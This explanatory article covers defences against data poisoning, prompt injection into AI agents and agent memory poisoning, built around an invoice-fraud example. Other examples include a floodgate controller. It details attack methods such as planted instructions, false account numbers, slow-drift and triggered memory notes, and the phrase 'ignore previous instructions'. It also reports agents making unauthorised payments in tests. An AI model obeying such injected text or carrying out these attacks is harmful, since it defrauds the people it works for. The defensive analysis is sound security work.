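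Pushes in random directions tend to cancel out, so a model can average them away unless they keep getting larger. Averaging 100 batches divides the variance of the noise by 100. If the attacker can make the variance grow as fast as the number of batches, averaging more batches doesn't reduce the noise, and again no method of this kind can guarantee success.

These are limits on guarantees, so they don't mean that every such attack will work. The proof uses an extreme case in which the attacker poisons every batch, leaving no honest data for comparison, and it covers only methods that use just the newest batch and the previous model. A developer with a few confirmed delivery times could see that 2.5 was wrong.

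Hu and Duan found two cases that a developer can defend against. In one, an attacker can do unlimited damage to a batch but poisons only a fixed number of batches, however long the training continues. This case is difficult because a sudden jump in the parameters may come from a poisoned batch or from an honest batch pulling the model back from an earlier attack.

The defence compares the last two updates in a way that cancels out the effect of everything before them. If the resulting score is far above its recent average, the system discards both updates and automatically rolls back to the model from before them. It may lose an honest update this way, but it is sure to remove the bad one. With *K* poisoned batches out of *T*, the remaining error is at most proportional to *K*²/*T*, so it shrinks towards zero as honest batches accumulate. In tests on two sets of photographs, with 10 of 100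 batches poisoned, the defence detected every attack.

The guarantee assumes a linear model, an attacker who alters only the answers in the data, not the questions, and a right answer that never changes. The last assumption is the most restrictive. If a new motorway made every delivery faster, the first uncorrupted batch of data afterwards could look exactly like an attack, and the system would discard it.

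A defence is also possible when an attacker may poison every batch, but only with limited noise that doesn't lean in any direction. Discarding suspicious batches would then leave nothing to learn from, so the defence changes how far each parameter can move. The delivery model might also have a parameter for the number of parcels. If nearly every van carried about the same number, the records would contain little information about the effect of parcels, so a little noise could move that parameter a long way. The defence makes it move more slowly. In tests on photographs, this kept accuracy higher than two standard methods did.

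The mathematical guarantee again assumes a linear model and altered answers only, and the proof that the defence learns faster than an earlier method covers only the special case where the weak points stay the same over time. The assumption about direction matters more in practice, because an attacker who wants a particular result has good reason to push towards it. The defence therefore seems better suited to careless ratings than to hostile ones. It wouldn't suit ratings like those in the GPT-4o episode either, if OpenAI is right that they favoured agreeable answers.

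## Filtering what an agent reads while it works

Harmful data in an update can't affect anyone until after training, but text that an agent reads while it works can take effect within seconds. The developer can't test that text in advance because nobody has written it yet.

Suppose an accounts agent can read a company's inbox and pay bills under £5,000. On Monday, an employee asks it to settle the invoices that arrived over the weekend. One of them claims to come from Harlow Timber and asks for £4,800. A line in small print tells any AI system handling the message to pay the account ending in 4471. The agent works like this:

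1. The software gives the model the employee's request and a list of tools.
2. The model asks for the weekend's emails.
3. The software fetches the emails and adds their text to the model's input, below the employee's request.
4. The model writes its next piece of text, which may be a command to the payment tool.
5. The software runs the command.

The weak point is step 3, where a stranger's words enter the model's input alongside the employee's. If the model then follows instructions in the small print, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection.

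### Why agents are harder to protect than chatbots

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command apart from the user's text so that the database can never run the text as a command. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that language models have no such separation. A model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and any markers a developer puts around an email are part of that same sequence of tokens.

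A filter also can't delete every instruction in the email. A legitimate invoice contains many, such as "pay within 30 days" and "quote this reference", and the employee wants the agent to follow some of them.

A user who tricks a chatbot mostly changes their own answer, but a stranger who plants instructions in text that an agent reads can change what the agent does for someone else. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August 2026 results for both kinds of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks in which the user tried to override higher-ranking instructions, and on 3.77% of attacks hidden in tool output. The two tests used different attacks, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much harder the agent's job is.

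Attackers also don't need to know who uses an agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that obeys it.

### Scanning text with a classifier

A classifier for live input scores how much the text returned by a tool looks like an injected instruction. The software can then withhold the text, warn the model or stop the task. Some filters return an edited version instead. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DataFilter, which reads an email alongside the user's request and removes hostile instructions while keeping the rest.

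The simplest filters look for known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". David C advises against relying on these, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Trained classifiers do better. Anthropic uses classifiers that it calls probes to inspect tool results in many of its products. For its July 2026 system card on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested the probes against an attacking program that made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The probes reduced the attacker's success rate from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success from 13 to 4. For the older Opus 4.8, they reduced the success rate from 7.03% to 2.09%. In both cases the probes stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is useful, but security still depends heavily on the model's own ability to resist attacks.

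False alarms are a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots because agents read so much. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, and its mistakes are unrelated, a task that involves reading 50 harmless documents has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer who tires of interrupted tasks will raise the threshold for flagging, and more attacks will get through.

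A second classifier can check the action the model is about to take. Anthropic combines this check with its probes in a setting called auto mode. In tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. They succeeded in 11 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode.

Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. The argument is more convincing for a strange action, such as sending a month of internal messages to an unknown address, than for a payment. Paying £4,800 to a timber supplier is the agent's job, and an action classifier given only the payment cannot detect that the account number is wrong.

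The hardest email to catch says only that Harlow Timber's account now ends in 4471, with no instruction to the agent. The employee has already told the agent to pay, so the attacker just needs to supply a false fact.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

A developer can also train the model to give some sources priority over others. Markers in the conversation show who wrote each part, and the model is trained to follow the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed this by comparing language models with operating systems, which give the core of the system more privileges than ordinary programs. Language models at the time treated every instruction as if it had the core's privileges.

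That early method had three levels and was tested on GPT-3.5. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and treats violations of the top levels as more serious.

*SecAlign* (2024) trains a model to prefer answers that follow the user over answers that follow instructions planted in the text it reads. Suppose the user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains a planted request for a list of fruit. Training makes the summary more likely and the list less likely. Nobody has to grade the answers by hand, because the better answer is always the one that follows the user.

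Its successor, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), builds each training example from two ordinary ones:

1. Take a request with its document, such as "summarise this email".
2. Take an unrelated request and plant it at a random position in that document.
3. Have the original model answer the first request without the planted text. This is the good answer.
4. Have it answer the planted request by itself. This is the bad answer.
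5. Train the model to prefer the good answer.

Step 5 measures progress against a frozen copy of the original model. If the frozen copy is twice as likely to write the bad answer as the good one, and the model in training is equally likely to write either, the ratio of good to bad has doubled, and training increases it further.

The planted text appears at random positions because a model that always saw it at the end of a document might learn to ignore endings. Using the model's own answers avoids accidentally teaching it a new writing style. The finished model needs no extra computation when it runs, whereas a separate classifier does.

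OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, a program that invents attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement may be smaller against unfamiliar attackers, because the same approach supplied attacks for both training and testing.

Training makes the model more likely to follow the right source, but nothing enforces this. Published defences have generally done worse against attackers who adapt to them. A strong ranking of sources can also interfere with legitimate requests, for example when an employee asks the agent to follow the steps in an attached checklist.

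Ranking doesn't help with the false account number either. The employee's instruction to "settle the invoices" doesn't conflict with the false claim that "our account ends in 4471", so the model can follow the instruction and still pay a thief.

### How CaMeL separates decisions from untrusted text

Classifiers and training are both meant to stop a model from obeying hostile text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, sets the agent's permitted actions before any model reads the text. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split an agent's work between two language models.

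One model is the planner. It sees the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which for the weekend's invoices might amount to this:

1. Fetch the emails that arrived since Friday.
2. For each invoice, ask the reader for the supplier, the amount and the account number.
3. Pay that amount to that account.

The reader is another language model, which has no tools. It receives an email and returns the values the program needs. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program and passes the values from step to step without showing them to the planner.

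If the small print fools the reader, the reader may return a wrong value but can't add a step, such as forwarding the company's messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. An email can still affect which steps run if the plan contains a choice, such as paying overdue invoices first, but every option was in the plan from the start.

In this case, however, a wrong value is all the attacker needs, because the plan already includes a payment. CaMeL therefore attaches labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The labels might look like this:

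| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Account ending in 2093 | The company's supplier list | Accounts staff, the bank |
| Account ending in 4471 | An email from outside | Accounts staff, the sender |
| £4,800 | An email from outside | Accounts staff, the sender |
| Total of unpaid bills | The company's ledger | Accounts staff |

The labels stay with the data as the program uses it. If the program adds the £4,800 to the ledger's total, the interpreter records that the result depends partly on an outside email.

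Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the requested action, the values and their labels. The policy either allows the action or refuses it and gives a reason. One policy might refuse to email the total of unpaid bills to anyone outside the accounts department. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a payment rule that allows the agent to send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source.

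This rule would stop the payment to 4471. It would also stop the agent from paying any invoice that arrives by email, since the amount is in the email. The company could write a looser policy that takes the account number from its own supplier list and accepts an emailed amount if it matches an order. The agent could then pay a genuine Harlow Timber invoice to the account ending in 2093. Under either policy, the agent would refuse even a real change of bank details sent by email, so a person would have to confirm it. CaMeL lets the company predict such false rejections, but somebody still has to decide which ones are acceptable.

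#### Results and weaknesses

AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests whether agents can do useful tasks while resisting injected instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, while Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness. They also report that CaMeL was much more secure than simpler methods such as repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.

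CaMeL suits tasks that the planner can plan in advance. A request to pay invoices is easy to plan, but "deal with whatever is in my inbox" is not, because the right steps depend on emails that the planner isn't allowed to read.

The protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL: a coordinator, one that reads a database, and one that sends messages. They asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

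The planners of the coordinator and the database agent never received the planted text, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinator included the summary in its written request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats such requests as coming from its user, so its planner accepted the planted instruction as legitimate and added a step to email the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

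The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Ordinary attacks seem to rarely exploit the gap, though an attacker who knows about it could target it. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the drop was small for the strongest models.

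Nikolaou and colleagues criticise the timing of CaMeL's checks. Because a policy applies to one action just before it happens, it can't easily express a rule about the whole job, such as a requirement that the agent close every ticket it opens. An agent may also spend a long time on a plan before a policy blocks the last step. Their extension checks the plan before anything runs, and if it finds a way the plan could break a rule, it sends that example to the planner to fix. It handles loops cautiously, so it sometimes blocks safe plans.

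Like CaMeL, Microsoft's FIDES controls where information can flow inside an agent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

### Current success rates

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents. The benchmark reuses attacks from those contests that worked on several models. They try to make an agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or send money without permission. These are the chances that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios:

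| Model | Source (2026) | Attacks in the set | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July | 1,130 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, September | 1,804 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, September | 1,804 | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, July | 1,130 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, September | 1,810 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September | 1,810 | 8.5% |

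The newest models are clearly better than their predecessors, but comparisons between companies are unreliable. The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September. During that time, Gray Swan added scenarios and attacks, and Anthropic changed which safeguards were on. Sol's rate also rose on the larger set.

The two companies' test conditions also differ. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on. Anthropic left out the probes and other protections specific to prompt injection, but kept its general classifiers, which redirect some requests to the older Opus 4.8. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs but seems to have made little difference, since attackers succeeded in one of those 1,653 runs and four of the other 5,471. Anthropic also leaves out models that contestants attacked directly, because attacks designed for a particular model tend to work better on it.

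Results also vary with how the agent operates. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. An agent that clicks through a bank's website may therefore face more risk than one that uses a payment tool, even if both run the same model.

Earlier figures were even harder to compare. In its coverage of the spring releases, VentureBeat noted that OpenAI tested only one setting, used attacks it already knew, and reported the share of attacks resisted, while Anthropic reported the share that succeeded. The shared benchmark is an improvement, but such percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, not the chance of a real breach, as TechRepublic cautions about OpenAI's tests.

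An agent can also send money wrongly without any injection, and even a perfect injection filter would not prevent these mistakes. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests and Sol in 38.0%. When OpenAI gave the models a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 4.3% for Astra and 7.4% for Sol. The tests were deliberately difficult, so the rates should be lower in normal use.

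### What happens when attackers try again

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 200 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the filter stops them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 87%. That chance falls to about 18% if the filter stops 99.9% of attempts, and to about 2% if it stops 99.99%.

Real attack attempts aren't independent. In Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 5 without probes, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If the 200 attempts per scenario had been independent, attackers should have succeeded at least once in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. When Opus 5 operated a computer through the screen, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on the older Opus 4.6 worked 17.8% of the time in one such setting, and that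 the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that level by the eighth.

Some tasks seem vulnerable and others seem to resist almost every attack, so an attacker gains little by repeating attempts against a resistant task. The 87% figure is a better guide to an attacker's chances when the targets vary, as when one email goes to 200 companies whose agents have different tools and instructions.

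Repeated attempts also give the defender a chance to notice an attack. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. A company could pause automatic payments after several suspicious emails in a day, though it would then pay some honest suppliers late.

### Whether the problem can be removed

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection was. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted assistant that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers. Since no product can remove the risk, he advises developers to limit the damage with ordinary software that constrains what the agent can do. One simple way to do this is to reduce an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may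 not be suitable for a language model.

He also warns that companies are now adding language models to most of their software much as many websites once adopted SQL databases, without planning for injection attacks. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after the technology had spread, and safer defaults became normal only after years of breaches.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is more hopeful, though it notes that OpenAI also admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Its headline relies on the browser test in which auto mode stopped all 1,290 attack attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2%, which could still cause trouble for a company whose agent reads thousands of strangers' web pages a day. Attackers also succeeded in 11 of the scenarios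 when the safeguards were off, so the model alone had not solved the problem.

CaMeL is a stronger reply because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. It is also compatible with David C's view that a model can't reliably separate instructions from data, since it assumes that the reader will sometimes fail to do so. He cites Debenedetti and colleagues' work as one of the first major publications on preventing the harm through design. However, CaMeL requires that labels stay attached to the data. If the agent saves the account number to memory without its label, a planner could later treat it as the company's own information.

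## Filtering what an agent remembers

An agent that saves notes can learn without retraining. It can learn a supplier's new bank details in seconds, whether they are correct or false.

### How a note becomes a payment

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes agent memory with two operations. When a session ends, the software updates the memory:

new memory = update(old memory, record of the session)

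Before a new session, the software searches the agent's memory for notes relevant to the request and adds them to the model's input. The record of a session includes whatever the agent's tools returned, so an outsider's email can influence the memory update even if the outsider has no access to the memory.

The search often ranks notes by how similar they are to the request. Suppose an employee asks the accounts agent to pay Harlow Timber, and the memory contains these notes:

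| Note | Similarity | Saved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow Timber's account ends in 4471 | 0.91 | 3 weeks ago | Outside email |
| Harlow Timber's account ends in 2093 | 0.90 | 14 months ago | Supplier list |
| Harlow Timber delivers on Thursdays | 0.74 | 5 months ago | Employee |

If the software retrieves only the top note, the model's input contains the false number and nothing to suggest a problem. Retrieving the top two notes makes it possible for the model to detect that they conflict.

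Some agents also save records of how they handled earlier tasks, so they can repeat what worked. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) planted false records of past successes, and *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) studied forged entries in an agent's history of its own reasoning. An attacker could, for example, forge a record that the accounts agent changed a supplier's bank details last month without phoning anyone, and that all went well. A filter that looks for account numbers would pass this record, and the record could make the agent careless with every supplier.

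### How a false note lasts and spreads

A false note can affect an agent for as long as it stays in memory, and an agent may load some notes without searching for them. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, loads its core notes at the start of every session, according to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026). A false line in those notes therefore reaches every later conversation.

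If a whole department shares one memory, an email to one employee can redirect a payment that another employee requests. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the attacker was an ordinary user who only sent queries to an agent, and the victims were other people who used it later. The paper recommends isolating memories and authenticating users. But if memories are isolated, when one employee confirms that Harlow Timber really has changed banks, nobody else's agent learns about it.

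Agents can also pass notes to each other. Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, explains in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that an agent reading another's memory inherits any hidden errors in it.

An agent can save harmful memories even when nobody is attacking it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied how notes from harmless tasks can make an agent less safe on later, unrelated ones. For example, an employee in a hurry might tell the agent to stop asking questions about a stationery order. If the agent saves this as a general preference, it may not ask about a £4,800 payment either.

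### How often attacks succeed

A memory attack works only if the agent saves the false note, retrieves it later and acts on it. The query-only attack, MINJA, got its notes saved more than 95% of the time and achieved its goal more than 70% of the time.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the conditions behind those figures as idealized. It tested the attack on agents that look up patients' records for clinicians, where a successful attack could retrieve the wrong patient's file. The attack became much less effective when the memory already contained legitimate notes. This makes sense, because a false note in a busy hospital's memory has to outrank many genuine notes on the same subject.

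Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* reports on GhostWriter, a later attack developed at New Mexico State University. In tests, agents saved its notes about 98% of the time, and the notes went on to take effect about 60% of the time.

Another attack, MemGhost, required a single email. In 56 test cases, it had to plant a false note, keep the agent from mentioning it, and influence an answer in a later session. It did all three in 87.5% of runs against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 71.4% against an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents worked in the background in these runs, and success was generally lower when the user could see the agent's reply. The test began with the email already in the inbox, so, as The Hacker News points out, it didn't measure how many such emails a spam filter would stop.

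The attack's success depends heavily on what the user asks for later. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), agents retrieved the planted note in 94–98% of tasks related to the attacker's goal, but in only 13–18% of unrelated ones. When a separate program chose which notes to retrieve, complete attacks on agents' actions succeeded in 3–66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in 5% or fewer of unrelated tasks. The low rates on unrelated tasks matter little to an attacker who wants to redirect payments to Harlow Timber, since the employee will eventually ask the agent to pay Harlow Timber.

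The same team tried 25 of its attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. These results show that real products are vulnerable, but they overstate how often a new attack would work, because the team picked attacks that had already worked in its main tests.

### Evidence of real use

The clearest evidence of memory poisoning outside the laboratory involves marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary businesses were using web links to try to make AI assistants remember them and recommend them as sources. It had seen attempts against several assistants. The results varied by product and changed as protections improved. An attacker could use the same method to steal a payment, which is much more serious than biasing a recommendation.

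Habler and his colleagues at Cisco developed MemoryTrap, an attack on the memory of the programming agent Claude Code, and disclosed the flaw, which has since been fixed. Habler says a single poisoned memory could spread between sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a task). This is good evidence that a widely used product had the weakness, but it isn't evidence that criminals exploited it.

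David Kasabji of the security company Conscia thinks that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely and that most examples come from researchers (O'Flaherty, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, November 2026). He is probably right, though memory attacks are hard to count. A company that pays the wrong account may blame an ordinary fraudulent invoice and never check the agent's notes from three weeks earlier.

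### Why checking each step separately fails

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The study appeared in *IEEE Access*, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), and covered four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. In an article that Stuff reprinted, Karimipour's co-author explains that slow drift and backdoor triggers could get past checks of individual steps because their effects appeared only in later interactions.

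Slow drift is hard to filter, as a made-up example shows. The accounts agent remembers that it can pay invoices under £500 without phoning the supplier. An attacker gets it to save a series of notes, each raising this limit by 10%. A filter that flags any increase above 25% passes every note, but after ten of them the limit is almost £1,300. Comparing each note with the original limit would catch the drift at the third note, as long as the company had kept a record of that limit.

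*Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) studies notes with a trigger. These notes have no effect until the user raises a sensitive subject, and then they make the agent leak private data. An agent with such a note would pass a test in which nobody mentioned that subject.

Watching for a steady rise in suspicious behaviour can also miss attacks, because some of the 2,614 attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they succeeded. The co-author therefore recommends judging the whole sequence of interactions. The attacks were all simulated, so the study can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are, and neither published account gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate for this method.

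### Checking a note before saving it

The simplest place for a filter is between the session and the memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal from the security company Forcepoint for software that would save each note with its source, whether a user has confirmed it, and a risk score. Wording meant to shape future behaviour, such as "from now on", would raise the score, and so would a supplier or contact the agent has never seen. Payment instructions and bank details would count as risky whatever their source. If a new note contradicted an old one, the software would hold it until the user decided.

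The filter could handle the email about Harlow Timber like this:

1. The source is an outside email, so the note starts with a high score.
2. The note contains bank details, which raises the score further.
3. The memory already lists an account ending in 2093, so the software holds the note.
4. It asks the employee to confirm the new number.

A real change of banks would go through the same steps, so the outcome depends on step 4. An employee who has just read the email may well click "yes" because of it. A safer rule would be to phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

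Checking for contradictions also protects whichever note arrived earlier. If the false number is already in memory, the filter will hold the true one.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection stop only some memory attacks. One likely reason is that a false note doesn't need to contain an instruction. The paper also found that saving and retrieving notes more freely, which helps agents with long tasks, gives attackers more opportunities. A developer can therefore make an agent safer by letting it remember less, but the agent will also be less useful.

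Published results for these filters are still limited. Digital Trends reports that AM-Sentry, a defence by GhostWriter's creators that combines screening with stricter rules for managing memory, significantly reduced the attack's success and kept the agent useful, but it gives no figures. The health-record study's own defences were very sensitive to the threshold for trusting a note. A threshold that was too strict blocked every note, so the agent would learn nothing, while one that was too loose missed subtle attacks.

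A filter that learns from attacks can itself be attacked. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studied a defence that adds a new rule after each harmful episode. An attacker could cause it to save a rule that still blocked the original attack but also kept the agent from doing legitimate work. For example, after one fraudulent email, an accounts agent might save a rule to ignore all messages about bank details. The rule would block that fraud, but the agent would also miss real notices that a supplier had changed its bank details.

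### Checking notes at retrieval

A filter can also check notes when the agent is about to use them, which helps if they looked harmless when it saved them. A common idea is to give older notes less weight. Suppose the software halves a note's weight every 12 months and multiplies the result by its similarity. It also multiplies by 0.3 if the note came from an outside email:

| Account | Similarity | With age | With age and source |
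|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in 4471 (false) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Ends in 2093 (true) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Ranking notes by age alone makes the problem worse, because the false note is newer. Considering the source corrects the ranking here, but it would also have pushed down an honest email about a new account. Counting how many notes agree doesn't help much if the attacker can send several emails.

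*MemShield* bases its defence on this last weakness. An attacker who plants many notes together tends to leave traces in their metadata, so *MemShield* checks whether the retrieved notes share a writer, arrived in a burst or came from the same context. The tests covered 12 attacks, four language models, three retrieval methods and four datasets. The metadata check caught at least 93% of the poisoning. Using a language model to judge each note separately caught 31% with a large Llama model and none with a smaller Mistral model.

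Uncertain batches go to a language-model judge. A method called split-conformal prediction puts a mathematical limit on the judge's false alarm rate by using batches known to be clean to set the threshold. If a developer scores 999 clean batches and sets the threshold at the 50th-highest score, a new clean batch has about a 5% chance of exceeding it and causing a false alarm, as long as it resembles the others.

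This limit is an average over all clean batches, so some kinds of honest batch may trigger many more false alarms than others. For example, a new employee who enters 60 suppliers' details in one afternoon creates a burst of notes from a single writer, which could trigger a false alarm. The metadata check is designed to detect coordinated attacks, so it would probably miss a single false note like the ones MemGhost planted.

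The risk that grows as harmless notes accumulate may also be detectable at this stage. *Remembering More, Risking More* reports that a monitor could detect risk from the retrieved notes before the agent wrote its answer. The monitor caught most of the risky cases, but that doesn't rule out many false alarms.

### Checking before the agent acts

Since some false notes will get through, a company can limit what the agent may do with a note that nobody has confirmed. The agent could use such a note to decide when to expect a delivery but not where to send money. The software doesn't have to recognise an attack to apply this rule, but every note has to keep its source label, as CaMeL's values do within a session, and someone has to list the high-stakes actions.

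The agent can also look up important facts in an authoritative record. *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project by Arora and Menon, trained an attacker that became good at getting the agent to save and retrieve false notes. The attacker still had difficulty taking over the agent completely, because the agent could use tools to find the true value and often gave that value even after reading the false note. One small project can't settle the question, but it suggests a sensible design for payments, which is to keep account numbers in the supplier list and out of the agent's memory.

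A monitor can also check the order of the agent's actions. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) found that, for attacks on some agents to succeed, the agent had to look up a fact in memory before sending an email. A monitor can look for that sequence without reading the note. The pattern holds only where the agent uses a visible memory tool to find out where to send something. If the software loads the notes automatically, as OpenClaw does with its core files, there may be no lookup to detect.

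### Deleting a false note and its copies

Suppose Harlow Timber complains that it hasn't been paid, and the company discovers the false account number. Deleting the original note may not solve the problem. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), the paper that introduced GhostWriter, notes that a memory system may summarise notes, replace old ones or merge new details into them. The false number could have travelled like this:

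1. On Monday, the agent saves the number from the email as note A.
2. On Friday, the software merges note A into note B, a list of all the suppliers' accounts, and deletes A.
3. The following week, the purchasing department's agent copies note B into its own memory as note C.

A search for notes that came from the email now finds nothing, because A no longer exists. A search for "4471" finds B and C but would miss a note saying that Harlow Timber had recently changed banks.

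With provenance, each note lists the notes and documents it came from. The company can start at the email and follow the links to A, B and C, even if A's text is gone. It can then rebuild B from its other sources and keep the correct details of 60 other suppliers. It can also use the same records to find which payments relied on the false number.

Summaries can also make an outsider's claim look like the agent's own knowledge, which Habler calls "trust laundering". Promptfoo's *Long-Term Memory Authority Laundering* lists a paper that proposes tying a note's authority to its origin. Under that scheme, the false number in note B would have no more authority than an outside email, however often the software rewrote it.

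Deciding what counts as a source is harder. A model that reads 20 notes before writing a new one doesn't reliably report which of them it used. The cautious solution is to record all 20 as sources. But if the false note was loaded at the start of 30 sessions, and each session saved four notes, the company would have 120 suspect notes, most of them about things like delivery days.

A company can narrow the list by replaying a session with one note removed at a time and checking whether the agent still makes the wrong payment. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that this requires replaying all the agent's actions once for every retrieved note, so 20 notes mean 20 full replays. The method also fails if notes B and C both contain the false number, because the agent will make the same mistake when only one of them is removed. The company could instead keep all 120 notes out of payment decisions and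 check the ones about suppliers first.

Habler also recommends giving memories an expiry date, which limits the damage from false notes that nobody has noticed. If supplier notes expired after 90 days, the agent would forget the false number, but it would also forget true notes, and an employee would have to confirm them again.

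## Rejecting inputs in systems that control physical processes

A controller that rejects a reading still has to act without information it needed, because most physical processes continue in the meantime. The warfarin model only predicted doses on paper, but a pump connected to a patient delivers some amount every minute, even if that amount is zero. By contrast, an accounts agent that flags an account number as suspect can leave the invoice unpaid for a day while somebody checks.

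Suppose a controller opens a floodgate when a river rises, and its sensor reports a jump of 50 centimetres. The jump could be a sensor fault or a real flood. Rejecting the reading is also a decision to keep the gate shut, which is a bad decision if the flood is real.

### What to do after a rejection

The controller has five common fallbacks, and each is dangerous in some situations:

| Fallback | At the floodgate | When it is dangerous |
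|---|---|---|
| Another sensor | Read the gauge on the opposite bank | The same ice or debris has affected both gauges |
| The last good value | Assume the river is where it was ten minutes ago | The river is rising fast |
| A slower or more limited mode | Open the gate gradually | The water rises faster than the gate opens |
| A person | Call the duty engineer | Nobody answers in time, or the engineer sees only the same bad reading |
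| Shutdown | Cut the power to the gate | The gate stays shut during a flood |

Shutting down is usually safe for a conveyor belt but never for an aircraft in flight. Reusing the last good value is harder to judge because the value is almost right at first and becomes less accurate over time. Its use therefore needs a time limit, and the controller needs a safe way to return to live readings when that limit expires.

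### When to reject a reading

A simple rule weighs the two possible mistakes. If *p* is the chance that a reading is bad, the controller should reject it when:

*p* × harm of accepting a bad reading > (1 − *p*) × cost of rejecting a good one

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a reading is bad, and that accepting a bad reading would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from accepting it is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. If rejecting a good reading would do 10 units of harm, the expected harm from rejecting is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, so the controller should reject. If rejecting a good reading would do 50 units of harm, the expected harm from rejecting is 49, so the controller should accept the same reading. The two expected harms are equal when rejecting a good reading does about 20.4 units of harm.

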